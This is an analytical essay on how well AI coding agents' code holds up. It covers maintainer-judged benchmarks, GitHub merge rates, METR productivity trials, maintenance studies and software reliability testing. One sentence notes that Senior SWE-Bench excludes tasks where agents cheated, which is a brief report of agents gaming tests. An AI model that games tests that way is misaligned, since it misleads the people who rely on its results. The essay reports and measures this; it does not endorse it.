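Claude Opus 5.5 led Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026, with a basic solve rate of 61.8% and a tasteful solve rate of 39.3%. The table shows both rates for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

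| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

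More than a third of the best models' working solutions still fail on quality. But between the first and last models in each family, tasteful solves rose by 20 or 21 points, while basic solves rose by only 15 to 19. This is some evidence against METR's tentative finding that acceptance is falling further behind test scores. However, most of the improvement in the last column came with a single new model in each family, with no steady rise since.

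These results don't directly measure whether maintainers would accept the code. Snorkel AI checked its judges against human reviewers, but a language model could still judge code that resembles its own more leniently. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, which matters because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of human work. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.1% in mid-July and 34.7% two weeks later, after changes that Ehrenberg (2026) describes in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*. The new judges were slightly stricter, so the rise probably came from the other changes, which included running each task three times and excluding fewer tasks for cheating.

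Much of the difficulty may lie in working out what a vague request requires, since agents solved all but about five tasks when given versions with hints. At the July update, three models tied with 33 tasteful solves each, but they had only 13 of those tasks in common. Between them they solved 55 tasks, so no single model had reached the limit of what such agents could do.

In another benchmark, FrontierCode, maintainers set the standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others earn points for the weighted requirements they meet.

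In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and then use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings to a file, it would save only the first line of each long warning. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the agent's code.

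Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the standards stricter and the tasks larger. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Other models lost far more. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, so models that scored similarly on the easier version are far apart on this one. The share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as the score, because a mergeable solution can still lose points for small faults. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and included its own model in the comparison.

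### Merge rates on GitHub look much better

Projects on the code-hosting site GitHub already receive many pull requests from agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that reviewers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Only 4.4% of the rejections were due to a poor technical approach or poor code. These figures are hard to reconcile with maintainers rejecting half of all passing changes.

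The people behind these pull requests chose which tasks to give an agent and could correct the result before or after submitting it, while METR's agents had to attempt every issue alone. Some of the GitHub changes also had little independent review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that agent pull requests were much more likely than human ones to be merged by the person or agent who submitted them.

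A merge doesn't prove that anyone checked a change's main claim. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' changes meant to make software faster and found that only one in nine included a speed test. Acceptance rates also vary greatly between agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports 85.8% for OpenAI's Codex and 55.0% for GitHub Copilot. The gap could reflect the quality of the code, or it could arise because people use the two tools for different jobs and submit changes at different stages.

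The reasons for rejection are disputed too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) mentions one study in which the main reasons were abandoned reviews, duplicates and failing builds or tests, and another in which code that didn't work was the most common problem among rejected pull requests with review comments. Maintainers may close a good change because somebody else fixed the bug first, so a rejection on GitHub is weaker evidence about the agent than a rejection in METR's study.

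Even successful changes can take up more of a reviewer's time, which the merge rate doesn't measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Did AI make developers faster?

Agents may save less time than their test scores suggest if their changes need review and repair. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, as Fortune reported. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

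METR took the 18 issues in its first review study from this trial, which allows a rough comparison. The issues took people about 78 minutes each, and the agent's changes needed an estimated 42 minutes of repair. If repair were the only work required, starting from the agent's change would have saved 46% of the time. Developers in the trial, however, lost time when they used AI. They could use it however they liked, so the two situations differ, but the comparison suggests that describing a task, waiting for the AI and reading its code can take up all the time the AI saves. The repair estimates may also have been too low.

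In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

In February 2026, METR said these figures were unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

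Leaving out tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and a tenth that takes 20. AI saves 10% of the time on each of the nine and cuts the tenth to 2 hours, so the total falls from 38 hours to 18.2, or by 52%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%.

Developers can also be wrong about which tasks AI will speed up, as the first trial showed, but their predictions seem to be somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole follow-up and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. That supports METR's view that the raw figures are probably too low, although it doesn't show how large the benefit was on tasks that nobody submitted.

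Time was also hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and others said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. METR still thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, and their average answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. For future trials, METR is considering giving every developer a fixed set of tasks. That would stop developers from leaving out the tasks where AI helps most, but they would no longer work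 on tasks they had chosen in their own projects.

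## Make the software change, and see whether it still works

When a maintainer rejects a working change because it copies the tax calculation into a second file, they are predicting that the copy will cause trouble when the tax rules change. We can test such predictions by giving the software new requirements and seeing whether it still works. This also covers much of the remaining work that a release-day demonstration leaves out.

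### How much of the cost is maintenance

Maintenance means every change to software after delivery, including new features. Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins (1978), in *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, mentioned rough estimates of its share of all programming resources as high as 75% to 80%. Their own questionnaire, which 69 of 120 organisations answered, supported only the conclusion that maintenance takes much of the total. In a survey of 487 American organisations, Lientz and Swanson put it at 49% of all work.

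*A longitudinal study of development and maintenance* (Davidsen and Krogstie, 2010) lists twelve such figures, from 49% to 79%. Much of the spread comes from what people count. In the paper's own survey of 67 Norwegian organisations, maintenance took 35% of the IT department's work. The share is 66% if we leave out running the systems and helping users, and 74% if we leave out only running the systems and count helping users as maintenance. The 79% was a forecast that also counted user support. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) gives figures of over 90%, but those are shares of total software costs, while others in the same table are shares of staff time or of a company's IT budget.

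Most of these surveys also measure how a department divides its time in a given year, not how the work on a program is divided over its lifetime. Suppose a company builds one program a year, and each takes 100 hours to build and 20 hours a year to maintain for ten years. Maintenance is two thirds of the work on each program. But in the company's third year, when it has only two older programs to maintain, it spends 40 of its 140 hours on maintenance, or 29%.

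Half or more is therefore a reasonable guess for business software, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. Like Brooks's ratio, this estimate describes work done by people and may not apply to agents.

Much of this work adapts or improves software rather than repairing it. *Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, 2003) reports that in the 1978 survey, 17.4% of maintenance effort went into correcting faults, 18.2% into adapting software to a changed environment and 60.3% into improving it. The split varies a lot. Davidsen and Krogstie cite later work by Schach's team that found corrections made up 53% in three open-source products. Still, a test of maintenance should include new requirements as well as bugs.

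### SlopCodeBench: an agent extends its own program

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs in stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per program and 196 in total. One program is a code search tool that at first only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later, it has to handle other programming languages, search by the structure of the code, and fix what it finds. An agent that assumed Python throughout its early code will have a lot to rewrite.

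At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and the code it wrote last time, but no memory of writing it. It never sees the tests. Orlanski's team reports three solve rates, each stricter than the last:

- The core rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes all tests of behaviour that the requirements state or show in an example.
- The isolated rate requires it to pass every test for the current checkpoint, including rarer cases and error handling.
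- The strict rate also requires it to pass every test from earlier checkpoints.

The next table shows some of the results on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* in late November 2026.

| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
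| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate, at 16.3%, but this isn't its success rate at maintenance. Its three rates correspond to 136, 62 and 32 checkpoints. At 74 checkpoints it got the main behaviour right but failed another part of the new requirements, and at only 30 it met all the new requirements but failed an earlier test. Even those 30 may not be regressions, because the benchmark reruns all earlier tests, including any that the program has never passed. One unfixed mistake at the first checkpoint therefore rules out strict success at every later one.

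GPT-5.5's results show how early this happens. It had 29 strict successes, spread across half of the 36 programs. That is an average of 1.6 checkpoints for each program where it had any strict success, while the average program has more than five checkpoints. None of the 15 models in Orlanski's paper completed a whole program without failing a test.

Whether the gap is closing depends on how we measure it. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra, the difference between the core and strict rates grew from 46 to 53 points, but the share of core successes that were also strict successes rose from 17% to 24%. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5, that share rose from 16% to 19%. These changes are small, and the runs used different amounts of reasoning. At a lower reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra passed three fewer checkpoints under the strict measure, for a rate of 14.8%.

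### Do the hidden tests follow from the requirements?

The drop from core to isolated success is a fair criticism of the agents only if they could have known what the other tests would check. Orlanski and colleagues write that agents have to infer "unstated edge cases" from the requirements, while Snorkel AI describes them as "specified edge cases", which would be a quite different task for a programmer.

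In the first set of requirements for the code search program, every search rule must have a unique name, but the requirements don't specify what the program should do if two rules have the same name. It could stop with an error, ignore the second rule or use both. The requirements also don't specify whether a search for "aa" should find two matches in "aaaa" or three overlapping ones. If a hidden test covers either case, an agent can only guess the expected answer.

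Some evidence suggests that most of the tests are fair. A second author reviewed each problem, and the team used trial runs to find and fix ambiguous tests. The pass rate on tests of error handling also started at 80.1%, so agents could usually work out what those tests required. But as on ProgramBench, even a few unfair tests can greatly lower the strict success rate. Until someone outside the project checks the tests against the requirements, it is safer to treat the core rate as what agents achieve on clearly stated behaviour, and the other two rates as possibly too low.

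### Messier code, but not clearly more failures

Orlanski's team also measured the quality of the code, independently of whether it worked. Their measure of "erosion" starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" adds 1. Every function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the invoice program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%.

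The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

As the agents worked, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The main function of one program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled each of seven options with two nearly identical blocks of code, when one shared function would have been enough.

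For comparison, the team measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The team calculates that agents' code erodes five times as fast, but this compares erosion over a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature to a small new program, with erosion between two commits sampled from a human project's history.

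Some of this has changed with newer models. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, slightly below the human average, though its erosion is still 0.56. The verbosity figure may be unreliable, because the leaderboard also has a column for lines that match wasteful patterns, and the values in that column are far higher than the verbosity values, which is impossible under the definitions given.

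It is less clear that any of this matters for later work. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, practically zero. The number of lines correlated more strongly with that pass rate, at −0.212, and was also the best predictor of what the next checkpoint would cost.

An experiment with prompts supports the same conclusion. When the team told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but strict successes also fell, from 29 to 18. We would expect more checkpoints to succeed if messy code had been causing the failures. The instructions may have distracted the model from the requirements, which could have hidden a benefit from the cleaner code. GPT-5.3-Codex's strict rate didn't change.

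Success did fall as the programs grew, with the core rate across the models dropping from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. But SlopCodeBench can't show whether the agents' earlier code caused the drop or the later requirements were simply harder. Separating the two requires giving agents the same task twice, starting once from an agent's code and once from a person's.

### CodeThread: the same task on human code and on agent code

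In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues did this with a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the contents of the functions involved, keeping only the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a detailed description.

This produced two versions of the codebase, one with the original human functions and one with the agent's. The agent then tried to resolve the benchmark's original issue in each. The issue and the tests were the same in both, so any difference in the agent's success should come from who wrote the functions.

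Patel's team kept a task only if the agent's functions passed the project's existing tests but did not yet pass the tests for the issue. Otherwise, the agent might have started from broken code, or from code that already solved the problem.

The table shows how many percentage points the share of resolved issues changed by when agents built on agent-written code. The comparison uses the 406 tasks that passed the filter for all four models.

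| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code was the worse starting point in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. It was better in three and tied in one. Some of these differences mean very little because they come from only one or two tasks. FeatBench contributed only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points is one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 is two. The gains and losses of 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual are one task each.

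The totals across tasks are more informative. Claude and MiniMax each resolved 25 fewer issues on agent code than on human code, GLM resolved 39 fewer, and GPT-5 resolved the same number on both. The average drop across the four models is 5.5 points, which is hard to attribute to chance, but GPT-5's result suggests that the drop is avoidable.

The filter may make agent code look worse than it is. Many of the issues are bugs in the original human-written functions. If an agent rewrote such a function without the bug, its version already passed the tests for the issue, so Patel's team removed the task. Human code also has an advantage if the models memorized the original project, because a memorized fix will fit the original code better than an agent's rewrite.

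### What the complexity measures missed

Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 cases in which the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. They used a statistical model to find which features of the code predicted where the agent would succeed. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature made no difference.

For the functions written in the first step, two measures of complexity and two of length showed no sign of an effect. Their odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, but the ranges of uncertainty were wide, so a moderate effect is possible. Changes the agent made to how a function checks its input or handles errors mattered more. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

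Suppose the human-written version of a function in the invoice program stops with an error if an order has no customer. The agent's version fills in "unknown" and continues. No existing test covers such an order, so both versions pass. The next task is to show a warning for incomplete orders, and its tests rely on the original error. The warning never appears with the agent's version, even though its code may be short and simple.

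This explains only part of the difference. Another language model judged that such a change was directly related to the failed test in 20.6% of the 262 cases it examined, and unrelated in 74.4%. All the features together predicted the outcomes only weakly. Building on agent code therefore led to measurably worse results in this experiment, but most of the difference has no known cause.

### SWE-Maintain: three changes in a row

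*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences built from real changes in the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human programmers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agent never sees the tests.

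The team ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. On average, the agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. As a check, the team compared the two runs of the first task, where the starting code was identical. Those success rates differed by 1.8 points in the other direction, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

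The gap grew to 14.0 points when the agents also had to pass the tests from earlier tasks. They succeeded in 33.6% of attempts starting from human code and 19.6% of attempts starting from their own.

Most of this gap existed before the agent started work. In 68% of the pairs, the code the agent had left behind already failed at least one test from an earlier task, which Pan's team calls an inherited test failure. Nobody told the agents about these failures, so it isn't surprising that they almost never repaired them. Only 1.9% of the attempts that began this way ended with every test passing.

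Some of the 14.0 points therefore come from counting the same unfinished work again. If an agent gets refunds wrong in March and nobody tells it, the program will still get refunds wrong in April, even if the agent adds discounts correctly. The inherited failures also made the new tasks harder. Agents' success rate on those tasks was 7.6 points lower when they started from code that had inherited failures than when they started from human code.

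In one case, the agent worked on a library that reads lists of code changes. It had to add a function that accepts ordinary text, but its function lost the line endings when splitting the text into lines. Its next task was to let another part of the library accept text as well. The agent solved this when it started from the human code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier mistake and failed.

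The result was very different when the agent's earlier code passed all earlier tests. Pan's team had 619 pairs after removing the few tasks that this code had already solved and some with technical errors. The agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better. On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse, with an interval from 3.8 worse to 1.6 better. Neither result is clear evidence of a disadvantage.

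Even with the best combination of system and model, only 24% of sequences passed everything after all three tasks. If success on each task had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%, so successes cluster here too. The 619 pairs therefore come mostly from easier projects, and the result might not hold for harder ones.

### Code debt or inherited test failures?

Code debt is the extra difficulty of making later changes that comes from how code is written, even when the code passes its tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that building on agents' work is harder mainly because of inherited test failures, not code debt. But Patel and colleagues found code debt by this definition, since they measured an average drop of 5.5 points even after filtering out all code that failed existing tests.

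| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Rewriting functions that the next task involves | One or two real changes, typically 17 lines each |
| Projects | 78 projects in ten languages | 50 Python projects, typically 1,744 lines |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Length | Two steps | Three tasks |
| Effect if the inherited code passes its tests | −5.5 points on average | +2.7 points |

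The tasks may explain part of the difference. In CodeThread, the agent always works on functions that an agent wrote. In SWE-Maintain, the agent's earlier changes are small, and 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on them, so bad code has fewer chances to cause harm. But Pan's team found that agents were more likely to benefit from their own earlier code when it touched the functions the next task needed. We would expect the opposite if bad code were the main problem.

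The models may also matter. GPT-5 showed no overall drop in CodeThread, and both models in SWE-Maintain are newer. Running CodeThread with those two models would show whether the drop has gone away.

The filters may matter most. "Passes its tests" means something different in the two experiments, because a test can only reveal a mistake that it checks for. In the example with the missing customer, the agent's function behaves differently from the original, but the existing tests don't cover that order. CodeThread would count a later failure against agent code that passed its tests. If the project had a test for that order, the same mistake would be an inherited test failure, and the filter would remove the task.

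SWE-Maintain describes a similar case, in which an agent had to make a library for scheduled jobs work with a newer version of Python. The human programmer defined a missing name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code relied on the missing name, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair because people had written that later code to go with the human version, but the agent's repair was clearly narrower than the task called for.

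So the two experiments' results disagree less than their conclusions do. Both are consistent with agents leaving behaviour slightly wrong or incomplete, and with the tests catching only some of it. Neither experiment, nor SlopCodeBench's near-zero correlation, gives much support to the idea that long or complicated functions cause the next agent's mistakes. The unexplained part of CodeThread's drop could still come from code debt in the usual sense, and the sequences are too short to show what happens after fifty changes.

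What the company with the invoice program should check depends on which explanation is right. If inherited failures are the main problem, it should keep every test it has written, run them all after each change, and have the agent fix any failure before starting on something new. The agents in SWE-Maintain couldn't do this because the tests were hidden, so the gap would probably be smaller than 14.0 points for a company that lets its agents see them. Agents could then build on an AI-written program that passes a thorough set of tests about as well as they build on human code.

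If code debt is the main problem, the company has to try some changes to the program before relying on it, even if it passes the tests. It could ask for a second currency, then partial refunds, then a tax rate that depends on the delivery date, and rerun all the tests each time. It should choose these changes in advance and not tell the agent about them. This takes a few days at most and would also reveal inherited failures, so it is worth doing whichever explanation is right.

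A low score on such a test is weak evidence about the agent without a comparison. In SWE-Maintain, agents starting from human code still failed two thirds of the time when they had to pass both the new tests and the earlier ones. Only the additional failures when agents start from their own code can be attributed to that code.

### When a person has to make the next change

In all three benchmarks, an agent makes the later changes. That is the right test for a company that will leave all upkeep to agents, but not for one whose programmers will have to step in, because programmers might be bothered by things that agents aren't. Koskinen cites studies from the 1980s in which maintainers spent about half their time understanding the code they had to change, and an agent can read ten thousand unnecessary lines much faster than a person.

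The closest experiment with people is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other participants, who had to extend it without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or in the quality of what they wrote.

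This is good evidence that using AI doesn't automatically produce code that other people struggle with. But the experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents. The developers used assistants that completed their code or answered questions, and they decided what to keep. An agent that works alone for a day may leave code that no person has read. Borg and colleagues say later research should examine the risks that assistants will produce far too much code and that developers will lose their understanding of it as they hand over more of the thinking.

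Patel and colleagues considered having people work on agent code but decided against it because it would have required many developers. A smaller trial could still be useful. Researchers could take twenty programs that agents had built alone and twenty that people had built from the same requirements, all passing the same tests, and ask programmers who hadn't seen any of them to make the same change to each. Comparing the hours spent on each group would show how much harder, if at all, agents' code is for people to maintain.

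## Estimate the faults that testing has not shown

A program can keep working through several rounds of changes and still contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the code, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that results when an input triggers the fault. Suppose the invoice program calculates the wrong due date for any order placed on 29 February. The fault is always in the code, but it causes failures on only one day in four years, and tests that don't use that date won't reveal it.

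Most sizeable programs probably contain faults that testing has not shown. These faults matter for judging an agent if they will cause real trouble and a person's program would have had fewer.

### A few faults cause most of the failures

The best-known measurements come from IBM. In 1984, Edward Adams published a study of nine of the company's most widely used software products, in which he traced every failure report over several years to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) groups Adams's faults by how long a single user would run the product, on average, before encountering one. These are the averages across the nine products.

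| Years of use before one user meets the fault | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column gives the relative number of failures, which is each share of faults divided by the number of years. Cobb and Mills scaled these figures to add up to 100%. The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures. The two most frequent groups contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures.

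We would expect any given fault from the rarest group to appear once in 5,000 years of combined use, such as 5,000 customers each using a product for a year. IBM heard about these faults because it had so many customers. With ten customers, we would expect the same fault to take 500 years to appear.

The pattern was also similar across products, with the rarest group making up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults in each of the nine. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on what the software does, although IBM made all nine products. The true share of very rare faults is probably higher, because Adams could count only the faults that somebody had encountered.

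Adams concluded that customers gain most from early repair of a few frequent faults. For most other faults, a typical customer does better to wait until the fault causes trouble, because a repair can introduce a new one. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else, so people, like agents, break working software during maintenance.

Nagel and Skrivan found the same pattern in a controlled experiment. They ran programs many times on independently generated inputs, and their report, *Software reliability*, describes how widely the failure rates of individual faults varied. Butler and Finelli reprint the figures for one program in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. After the first repair, the program still failed on 98% of inputs. The next two repairs cut this 377-fold, to 0.26%,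 but three more cut it only to 0.077%, or about one input in 1,300.

### Ten common faults and ninety rare ones

Suppose the agent's invoice program has 100 faults. Ten of them each cause a failure in one run out of 100, and the other 90 each cause a failure in one run out of 100,000. In a million runs, the ten common faults cause about 100,000 failures and the 90 rare ones cause about 900.

The company now tests the program with 1,000 typical orders. Each common fault is almost certain to show up, but each rare one has only a 1% chance. The tests should expose all ten common faults and about one of the rare ones. If the agent repairs these 11 without adding new ones, the failure rate falls by 99%, but 89 of the 100 faults remain and cause about 890 failures in a million runs.

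An enthusiast and a sceptic could both cite this program to support their views. If ten people each use it once a day, they will see about one failure every four months, and can probably correct that invoice by hand. A bank that used similar software for a million payments a day would get about 890 of them wrong every day. The agent's ability is the same in both cases, but the program is good enough for the ten people and unusable for the bank.

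Exposing half of the remaining faults would take about 69,000 more runs, and repairing them would only halve the failure rate. The last faults take far longer to find than the first ones, even if they are no harder to repair, which is one explanation for the ninety-ninety rule.

Running 69,000 orders may be less of an obstacle for agents than for people, since a computer that takes a tenth of a second per run finishes in under two hours. But without a reference program to compare with, a person still has to check whether each invoice is right.

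The example assumes that the test orders resemble real ones. Many test suites are instead designed to run every part of the code, including parts customers rarely use. Cobb and Mills argued that such tests are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does, so most of the resulting repairs make little difference to users. They calculated from Adams's data that tests drawn from realistic use are 21 times as effective as these tests at extending the time between failures.

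Cobb and Mills were promoting Cleanroom, a development method that relies on this kind of testing. Their calculation also gives every failure the same weight, whether the program misaligns a logo or pays a refund twice. The company would do well to separately test the cases where a failure would be expensive, even if they are rare.

### Where the remaining faults are likely to be

Suppose testers found 30 faults in the invoice program's refund code and two in its layout code. The refund code might now be safer than the layout code because the testers have removed so many of its faults, or it might be riskier because whatever made it hard to write probably caused other faults that they haven't found.

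Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) tested the second idea in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*. They collected fault data from a large telecommunications system and checked whether the modules (parts of the program) with many faults before release also had many afterwards. The data didn't support this. According to a summary by Pipitone (2009), Fenton and Ohlsson did the study because software engineering had many rules of thumb about faults but few published measurements to check them against.

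Two replications found the opposite, that modules prone to faults before release tended to be prone to them afterwards too. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, studied three successive telecommunications projects, which differed from the original in size, duration and programming language. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, studied five consecutive releases of a large telecommunications system.

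The company should probably look harder at the refund code, since two of the three studies support this. But all three studies cover telecommunications software written by people, and the number of faults found also depends on where testers looked. If they spent ten times as long on refunds as on layout, the 30 faults might only reflect the extra time.

The overlap between two testers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults are left. Suppose one tester finds 20 faults in the invoice program and another, working separately, finds 30, with 12 faults on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 20, or 60%. If the second tester's 30 faults are also 60% of the total, the program had 50. The two testers together found 38, so about 12 remain.

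This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both testers to find. That is a serious problem if the testers are two copies of the same AI model, and people aren't fully independent either. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would have caused. When an agent tests its own code, the tests and the code are even less independent, which may be why Hamdi's team so often found the same error in both.

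### What a run of clean tests can show

If a program fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3/n

To show that the invoice program gets fewer than one invoice in 10,000 wrong, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

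The rule applies only if the runs are a random sample of real use. Thirty thousand simple orders from one country would show almost nothing about refunds or foreign taxes. The company's 200 original tests aren't a random sample either, because programmers chose them one by one. Even if they were, and the program passed them all, the rule would allow a failure rate of up to 1.5%, or one invoice in 67.

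The count also has to start again after each change to the program, since a repair can cause new failures. The company shouldn't run the test on many versions and keep whichever one passes. If an agent writes 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 3/n, then each has a 5% chance of passing n runs, and we would expect one to pass by luck. The company would need to test that version again on new orders.

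Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 what this kind of testing would require for software that controls aircraft. Such software could fail on only about one in a billion ten-hour flights. To see one failure at that rate, testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. They would need several failures for a good estimate.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this by measuring how much a program improved with each repair and projecting that trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with the program from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment. If the trend continued unchanged, which is the most convenient assumption, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that assessors can justify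 only fairly modest claims about reliability.

Despite these results, ordinary software may still be possible to test. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli assumed that tests would run no faster than the real system. They calculated that if a system handled one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days.

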